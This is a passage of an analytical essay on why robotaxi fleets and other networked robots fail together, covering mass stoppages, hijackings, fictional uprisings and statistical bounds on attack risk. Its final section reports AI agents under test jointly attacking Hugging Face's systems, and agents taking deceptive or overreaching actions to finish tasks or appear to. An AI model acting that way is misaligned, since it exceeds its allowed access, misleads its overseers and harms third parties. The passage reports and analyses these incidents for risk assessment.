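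The city's next two episodes had other triggers, and a rule about dark traffic signals would not have prevented them. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. In *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Campbell (2026) reports that several cars stopped on flooded streets during a storm in November, and that Waymo paused its service again.

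### Lost connections

A fleet can also stop when the city around it is working normally, as happened earlier at Cruise. Wired reported that on the night of 28 June 2022 nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with a company server and stopped around San Francisco over about 90 minutes. Some blocked the same downtown streets until staff moved them. Wired also reported that Cruise had lost touch with its whole fleet for 20 minutes that May.

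In August 2023, the day after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services, around ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district. Cruise said the crowd at a music festival several miles away had overloaded the mobile network that the cars also used.

The Wuhan stoppage was larger. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. Cars stood at junctions and on elevated highways, some in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports of waits of nearly two hours. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage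 in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) describes videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

The size of the Wuhan fleet is uncertain. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000 cars, and AFP at more than 500. If about 100 stopped, the failure hit roughly a tenth to a fifth of the fleet, so the cars probably did not all depend on whatever broke, or did not all need it at that moment.

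Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and Baidu had not published the cause by early September. A passenger quoted by FintecDaily said customer service had told him it was a network fault. A July commentary on the Chinese portal ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a rule to stop where they were. That would explain what passengers saw, but so would a faulty command from a server the cars could still reach.

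The emergency buttons and the customer service line seem to have failed at the same time. According to ifeng's technology desk, one passenger told reporters that his calls through the car's emergency button kept disconnecting and that he had to call customer service more than 20 times. A help line sized for occasional breakdowns will fail when many cars break down at once.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service for four months and restarted it in August in outlying districts. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China also stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles. This halted expansion by competitors whose cars had kept running. A draft national standard would require cars' onboard systems to handle lost communications or failed remote assistance.

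### Why cars stop, and whom it hurts

Stopping is the usual safe default because a stationary car can't hit a pedestrian and the software needs very little information to apply the brakes. Pulling over is often better for traffic, but it requires working sensors and a correct picture of the surroundings. The Cruise car in San Francisco was pulling over when it dragged a woman along the road.

Designers generally choose the default with one car in mind. A single robotaxi that waits thirty seconds at a dead signal only briefly delays the people behind it. Waymo has published no figure for how many crashes are prevented by asking for confirmation, but suppose it is one per 20,000 crossings. Over 7,000 crossings, that would be about a third of a crash on average. That may justify a few short waits, but hardly hundreds of cars standing in junctions while an ambulance tries to get through. Waymo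 says it set its confirmation rules during early deployment and has since had to adapt them to a larger fleet.

Stopped cars had been obstructing emergency crews long before the power cut. According to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year by early August. They included cars blocking fire stations or the way to an emergency, and cars driving into the scene of an operation. KQED reported that on 1 March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin.

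San Francisco objected in its *Application for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19144* that California had let Waymo start commercial service without requiring it to report such interference. The state has since defined a reportable "stoppage event" as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. But a two-minute stop on a quiet side street counts the same as one blocking a fire station, so measuring harm would also require the location and the number of people delayed.

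A better default would depend on where the car is. On a ring road, software that has lost its connection could drive to the next exit or hard shoulder if its sensors still worked. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it could take its turn without asking for remote confirmation. Both choices would slightly raise each car's risk of crashing but lower the risk of the cars blocking a city. They would also rely more on the onboard software, which is a problem if that software has failed.

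### One program in every car

When a human driver misreads the cones at roadworks, the driver behind will probably read them correctly. But robotaxis from one company run the same or nearly the same software, so if one misreads the cones, the next is likely to do the same. That may be why three Waymos entered the same construction zone in November 2026. If each had had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of entering, the chance of all three doing so would have been 1 in a billion. With the same software and the same cones, the second and third errors were much more likely once the first had happened.

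For the same reason, a recall can cover nearly the whole fleet, as the recalls over school buses and construction zones did. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes another recall of more than 3,000 cars, some of which had driven into standing water. Only a few of the cars in each recall had made the error, but the rest could have made it too.

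Identical software also lets a company fix every car quickly, whereas no one can correct every human driver who misjudges deep water. But the fix may leave part of the fault in place across the fleet, as the return of the construction-zone errors in November suggests.

An update can also introduce a fault into every machine that receives it, as the one behind the school-bus failures did. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. No robotaxi operator has disclosed an update that disabled its cars in this way.

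The standard precaution is a staged release, in which a small part of the fleet gets the new version first. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 550,000 a day, so 1% of it would drive about 5,500. A fault that appears once every 100,000 miles would take an average of 18 days to appear in those cars. If every car got the new version at once, the same fault would appear five or six times on the first day. The operator therefore has to choose between a long trial and a risky release, and a long trial is hard to justify when the new version contains an urgent safety fix.

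Releasing software in stages protects much less against faults that appear only in unusual conditions. A software version could run for months on 30 cars, or on 3,000, without showing how the fleet would behave in a blackout, unless one happened. Operators can simulate a blackout, but they have to think of it first, and the simulation has to include the remote staff and the telephone lines as well as the cars.

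### When somebody else takes control

An intruder can get in through the same connection that delivers updates. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed this with a Jeep Cherokee, which was not self-driving. Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist, agreed to drive it on a motorway near St Louis while they interfered from a house miles away. They operated the wipers and the radio, then stopped him from accelerating as lorries came up behind. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep rolled into a ditch.

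Nobody was hurt, and the researchers had told the manufacturer about the flaw months earlier. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days of the article. The number of vehicles mattered more than the stunt, because any of them could have had the same weakness. To fix it, owners had to visit a dealer or use a memory stick that the company mailed them, so some cars presumably stayed vulnerable for a long time.

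In May 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American cities, Australia's ABC News reported that October. In Minnesota an intruder shouted racial slurs at a family through the robot's speaker, and in Los Angeles one used a robot to chase a dog round the house. The intruders could also watch through the camera. ABC found only a handful of cases. Ecovacs blamed stolen passwords, though security researchers had warned the company about flaws in its robots months before.

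A flaw in robot vacuums from the Chinese drone maker DJI exposed many more homes at once. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his own DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller when he found he could access thousands of other people's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) puts the number at about 7,000 worldwide. He could have driven them, watched and listened through them, and viewed floor plans of the homes. According to TechSpot, he could access more than 10,000 devices in total, counting portable power stations on the same DJI servers.

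Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and there appears to be no public record of an attack that used it. DJI fixed the main weakness with automatic patches on 8 and 10 February, but at least one other flaw was still open a week later (DroneXL, 2026). The central servers that had exposed every vacuum also let DJI protect the vacuums far faster than Fiat Chrysler could protect its cars.

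The common-cause model is a poor guide to the risk of attack because it assumes that shared failures happen at random with a stable probability. An attacker chooses the moment, perhaps the worst one, and can wait until a fleet is large enough to be worth attacking. Five years without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the next five will be safe. The harm also depends on the machine, since a person who controlled seven thousand vacuums could spy on people and trip some of them, but could kill people with the same number of cars. There appears to be no public record of a hostile takeover of a robotaxi fleet.

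### A shared fault is not a shared goal

A shared cause can stop many robotaxis at once without any coordination between them, though a row of them blocking a junction can look coordinated to passers-by. In San Francisco, the cars were affected by the same power cut, ran the same program and waited in the same queue. In Wuhan, they probably relied on the same server. Each car would have stopped for the same reason if it had been the only robotaxi in the city, though in San Francisco its wait would have been much shorter. Thousands of hijacked vacuums could have moved together, but only towards a goal that a person had set.

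The San Francisco cars may have had too little coordination. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a junction could require moving certain cars first. Remote staff who handle each car separately may release one that is still blocked.

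## How the record compares with fictional machine uprisings

In films and novels about uprisings, machines act together and on purpose, whereas San Francisco's stranded robotaxis got in one another's way. No public record shows cars, household robots or weapons jointly hurting people for a goal that no person had set. But some of what a fictional uprising needs already exists, and the mileage figures make the absence of an attack so far look like stronger evidence against a future one than it is.

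### Four plots

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a network of American defence computers that concludes all humans are a threat. It starts a nuclear war, and its robots hunt the survivors. The sequel adds that Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to shut it down.

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, set in Chicago in 2035, humanoid servants are connected to their manufacturer's central computer, VIKI. VIKI calculates that people will destroy themselves unless somebody controls them, so it uses the robots to impose a curfew and overwhelm the police. When the hero destroys VIKI, the robots return to normal at once. Isaac Asimov, whose 1950 book gave the film its title, wrote robot stories partly to protest against plots like this. He called the habit of portraying robots as a menace the "Frankenstein complex".

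Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) has the widest range of machines. An AI called Archos kills its creator and then uses isolated attacks to test how people respond, including one by a domestic robot in a frozen-yogurt shop. People take these attacks for malfunctions. Months later, driverless cars hunt pedestrians, planes crash onto busy streets and lifts drop their passengers. The robot armies stop working when an android disables Archos's antenna.

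*Slaughterbots* (2017) is an eight-minute campaign film by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Its palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. A salesman boasts that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city, and unknown people then use them to murder politicians and student activists. The drones never rebel, and Russell said he wanted to replace the Terminator image with something more realistic.

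### What the plots require

All four plots need many machines to receive compatible instructions, share a harmful aim, have the physical means to hurt people and act at about the same time. In the three uprisings, the machines or the computer controlling them also stop people from switching them off.

| Condition | *The Terminator* | *I, Robot* | *Robopocalypse* | *Slaughterbots* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
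| Shared command path | Defence network | Permanent link to the manufacturer's computer | Virus and radio signals | Instructions that people program in |
| Shared harmful aim | Skynet's own: exterminate people | VIKI's own: control people for their protection | Archos's own: take humanity's place | People's: kill chosen victims |
| Physical means | Nuclear missiles, armed robots | Strong humanoids | Cars, planes, lifts, household robots | Explosive drones |
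| Simultaneous action | Nuclear war, then a worldwide hunt | Robots fill the streets of several cities | Attack everywhere at one "Zero Hour" | Swarms |
| Resistance to being switched off | Skynet attacks when operators try | Robots defend the central computer | Archos kills the man who tries | Not needed, since the attackers want the drones to work |

Fictional machines also have ready access to power and repairs. Skynet has its own factories, and Archos puts millions of people in forced-labour camps. Real robotaxis depend on chargers and staffed depots, and in July 2026 some Waymo cars ran out of charge after a few hours in holiday traffic. A hostile fleet could still do a great deal of harm before its batteries ran out, but it could not fight a long war.

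### Which conditions already exist

The next table compares the same conditions with recorded incidents. "None found" means no public account of a machine in ordinary use appears to describe such an incident.

| Condition | Self-driving cars | Household robots | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared command path | Yes: operators can recall or park many cars at once | Yes: DJI's servers exposed about 7,000 vacuums to one person | Yes: crews can launch drones with the same software as a group |
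| Shared harmful aim | None found | Only people's, in a handful of hijacked vacuums | Only people's |
| Physical means | Yes | Limited, except for mower blades and heavy humanoids | Yes |
| Simultaneous action | Mass stoppages, but no attack | None found | Yes: group launches of about six drones at Zaporizhzhia and reportedly ten near Bakhmut |
| Resistance to being switched off | None found | None found | None found, though nobody can recall a drone that has no radio link |

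Self-driving cars meet three of the five conditions for an uprising, since any large taxi service would have a command path, heavy vehicles and simultaneous movement. The harmful aim is a harder condition to meet, and adding more cars would not meet it. Driving software chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and investigators have traced its worst failures to ordinary design errors, such as discarding the record of where a pedestrian had been.

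Cutting the command link also affects different machines differently. In *I, Robot* and *Robopocalypse*, destroying one computer or antenna ends the attack. Losing the link would probably stop robotaxis too, because a car that can't reach its operator often stops where it is. This has caused chaos in ordinary city traffic, but it would be useful if an intruder took over the fleet's servers. An attack drone with no radio link carries on because nobody can call it back, so it is as dangerous to anyone in its path as a drone that resisted its operators would be.

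*Slaughterbots* is therefore the closest of the four works to the record. If Ukraine's account of Zaporizhzhia is right, small drones have already searched on their own for targets in a city. The differences are still large, since the drones' software apparently looked for propane tanks, not faces, and there were about six drones instead of thousands.

Experts disagreed from the start about whether the film's scenario was feasible. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued in December 2017 that armies were already developing ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and three co-authors replied that autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch as many as they could buy. The explosive is plausible. A Swiss government centre tested a three-gram charge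 on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine partly supports both sides. Soldiers there hang nets over roads, as Scharre would have predicted, and small drones still kill people in large numbers. But human pilots fly most of those drones, so the war provides little evidence about Russell's main worry, that an attack no longer needs a pilot for each weapon.

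### Counting from zero

A count of zero coordinated attacks invites the same calculation as a count of zero deaths. By the rule of three, the upper bound on a rate is about 3 divided by the exposure. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, apparently without a coordinated attack:

3 ÷ 271.3 = 0.011 attacks per million miles

This bound allows up to one attack per 90 million miles, which is far more than anyone drives in a lifetime. But Waymo's fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter by then, so the bound would allow roughly two attacks a year.

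Miles are also the wrong exposure, because an attack by a whole fleet would have a shared cause, and evidence about shared causes builds up with time, not distance. A better unit is the operator-year, meaning one company running a driverless fleet for one year. Nobody seems to publish a total, but 25 is a reasonable figure for illustration, about what five companies would accumulate in five years. With no attack in that time:

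3 ÷ 25 = 0.12

The upper bound is now about 12% a year for each operator. If ten companies ran fleets at that rate, there would be more than one attack a year on average. The bound is this high only because 25 operator-years is a short record, and hardly anyone believes the actual danger is that great. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 operator-years without an attack.

The choice of machines matters even more than the choice of unit. Factories have used robot arms for decades, and no coordinated attack by them appears to be on record either. If 10,000 factories had each used robots for ten years, that would add 100,000 operator-years, and the bound would fall to 0.003%. But most of those arms are bolted to the floor and repeat a fixed movement, so their record is very weak evidence about a fleet of cars that can drive anywhere in a city.

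A best estimate, unlike an upper bound, requires a prior opinion about how likely an attack is. Twenty-five years without an attack is too short a record to bring estimates based on very different opinions close together. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, which amounts to treating every possible probability as equally likely beforehand. For this record, his method gives 1 ÷ 27, or 3.7% a year. Someone who started with an estimate of 1 in 10,000, and held it as firmly as if it rested on 10,000 years of observation, would now put the yearly chance at 1 in 10,025.

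The count of zero also depends on whether anyone would recognise an attack. It would be obvious if a hundred cars drove at pedestrians on one evening. But if three cars attacked three people in different cities, the federal file would probably list three separate crashes, and investigators reconstruct only a small share of the crashes in that file. The record is therefore good evidence that no large attack has happened, but weaker evidence that no small one has.

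### The case for trusting past rates

Past rates are still the natural place to start because they come from events that happened, while authors choose how often imagined disasters occur. The failures on record have also had mundane causes, including a rule given the wrong priority, a power cut and a queue for remote help. This year's injury rate is the best number available to a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi home tonight. It should also predict next year's rate fairly well, because next year's robotaxis will mostly run revised versions of this year's software on much the same streets.

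Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave another reason to keep films out of such estimates in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Even a diligent science fiction writer is trying to tell a good story rather than forecast. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning would be dull, even if that ending were more likely than a heroic victory over robots.

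Stories also can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can put 30% on one outcome and 45% on another, but a novelist has to choose one and add details, each of which makes the whole less probable. Five independent details, each with an even chance of being right, have a 1 in 32 chance of all being right. Yudkowsky compares the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, to a "100-bit proposition", which is as specific as a prediction of 100 coin tosses. Someone who asks whether that plot will come true has skipped most of the work, which is finding evidence that singles it out from other possible futures.

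He objects to people using the plot of the Terminator films as if it were a historical case. They hear a proposal to build a very capable AI and reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite the fall of a medieval city. He doesn't accuse viewers of believing the films, and points out that nobody who had watched the series hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date it gives for the nuclear war.

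A film plot is not evidence that machines will rise up, and its failure to come true is not evidence that they are safe either. Yudkowsky considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, and he objects to such films partly because they make people picture marching robots instead of less familiar dangers. The five conditions in the tables come from these stories, so they can show how far the record is from the fiction, but a danger that no screenwriter thought of might not need all five.

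### Whether science fiction changes opinions

Films may also affect what people think of these machines, an idea popular among specialists. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Scharre as saying he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". Supporters of such weapons accuse campaigners of exploiting this influence with the phrase "killer robots".

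Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the idea in a survey experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They describe it on Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, to remind them of the fiction, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the words "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

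| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| "Killer robots" wording | No significant effect |
| Film questions first, whole sample | No significant effect |
| People who had seen a lot of science fiction | More opposed to autonomous weapons |
| The same people, with the film questions first | More strongly opposed still |

The last two results held only for the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition comes from real concerns about the weapons rather than scaremongering.

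The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion better than the claim that fiction hardly matters. With about 500 people in each half, chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points in a yes-or-no answer, so a smaller effect might have gone unnoticed. A list of titles is also a weaker reminder than a two-hour film. Nearly every American adult already knows roughly what the Terminator is, so both halves of the sample had been exposed to the idea long before the survey. A survey of people who grew up with Cameron's films also can't answer Scharre's question of what the debate would be like if the films had never been made.

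The link with viewing habits may not show influence, because people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch. Those who watch a lot may simply have thought more about technology. The reminder's effect on these frequent viewers is better evidence of influence because Young and Carpenter assigned the order of the questions at random, though the group was small.

Arguments about military need seem to change opinions of autonomous weapons more than frightening words do. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a blog post replying to earlier work by Carpenter, reports that public support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. Neither study asked people how likely they thought a machine uprising was. A person can oppose autonomous weapons without expecting them to rebel, so the results don't show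 whether films make people overestimate that risk.

### More capable machines

The rule of three assumes that the true rate stays the same, but a new kind of machine can have a new rate. No nuclear weapon had exploded by the end of 1944 because nobody had built one, so that record couldn't be used to predict whether one would explode in 1945. Similarly, a robot vacuum can't plot because it can't form a plan, but a household robot with general-purpose AI might not have that limit. On this view, the record of less capable machines can't set an upper bound on the risk from more capable ones.

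That reply is correct, but it doesn't supply a number. It would apply equally well to any imagined danger, so anyone relying on it needs independent evidence that capability brings, or at least can bring, a willingness to act together against people's wishes. The speed of change matters too. If machines improve gradually and people keep checking them, minor incidents should appear before major ones, and people can raise their estimate in time. A sudden jump in ability would give much less warning.

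There is now some evidence for software. In July 2026, during tests at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) jointly attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that, without proper safeguards, agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

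The attack shows that many AI systems can act together towards something their developers did not intend, as machines do in fiction. It doesn't show that they will try to hurt people. The accounts link the attack to a test the agents were taking and mention no injuries. A month earlier, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Skynet and Archos both seek long-term power, but according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the organisation knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain such power outside artificial scenarios.

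The attack also shows that a record with no attacks can seem to rule one out if the rate is calculated over a very small unit, such as a task. TechCentral.ie calls the attack unprecedented, so the count for such agents was zero until July. Dividing 3 by the millions of tasks that agents had completed would have given a negligible upper bound. But if five companies had each run such agents for two years, the bound would have been 3 ÷ 10, or 30% per company per year, and an attack in the next year would have been no great surprise.

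Very little of this carries over directly to the machines on the road. The agents in July were general-purpose programs that could write and run code, while a robotaxi's driving software has a narrow job and no obvious way to coordinate plans with other cars. A software agent could physically hurt people only if it gained control of a machine, either because someone connected it to one or because it broke into a fleet's servers as a human intruder might. No public account describes an agent doing this to a car, a household robot or a weapon. The incident is most relevant to robots directed by language models, which use similar technology. So far, these robots are few and not very competent.
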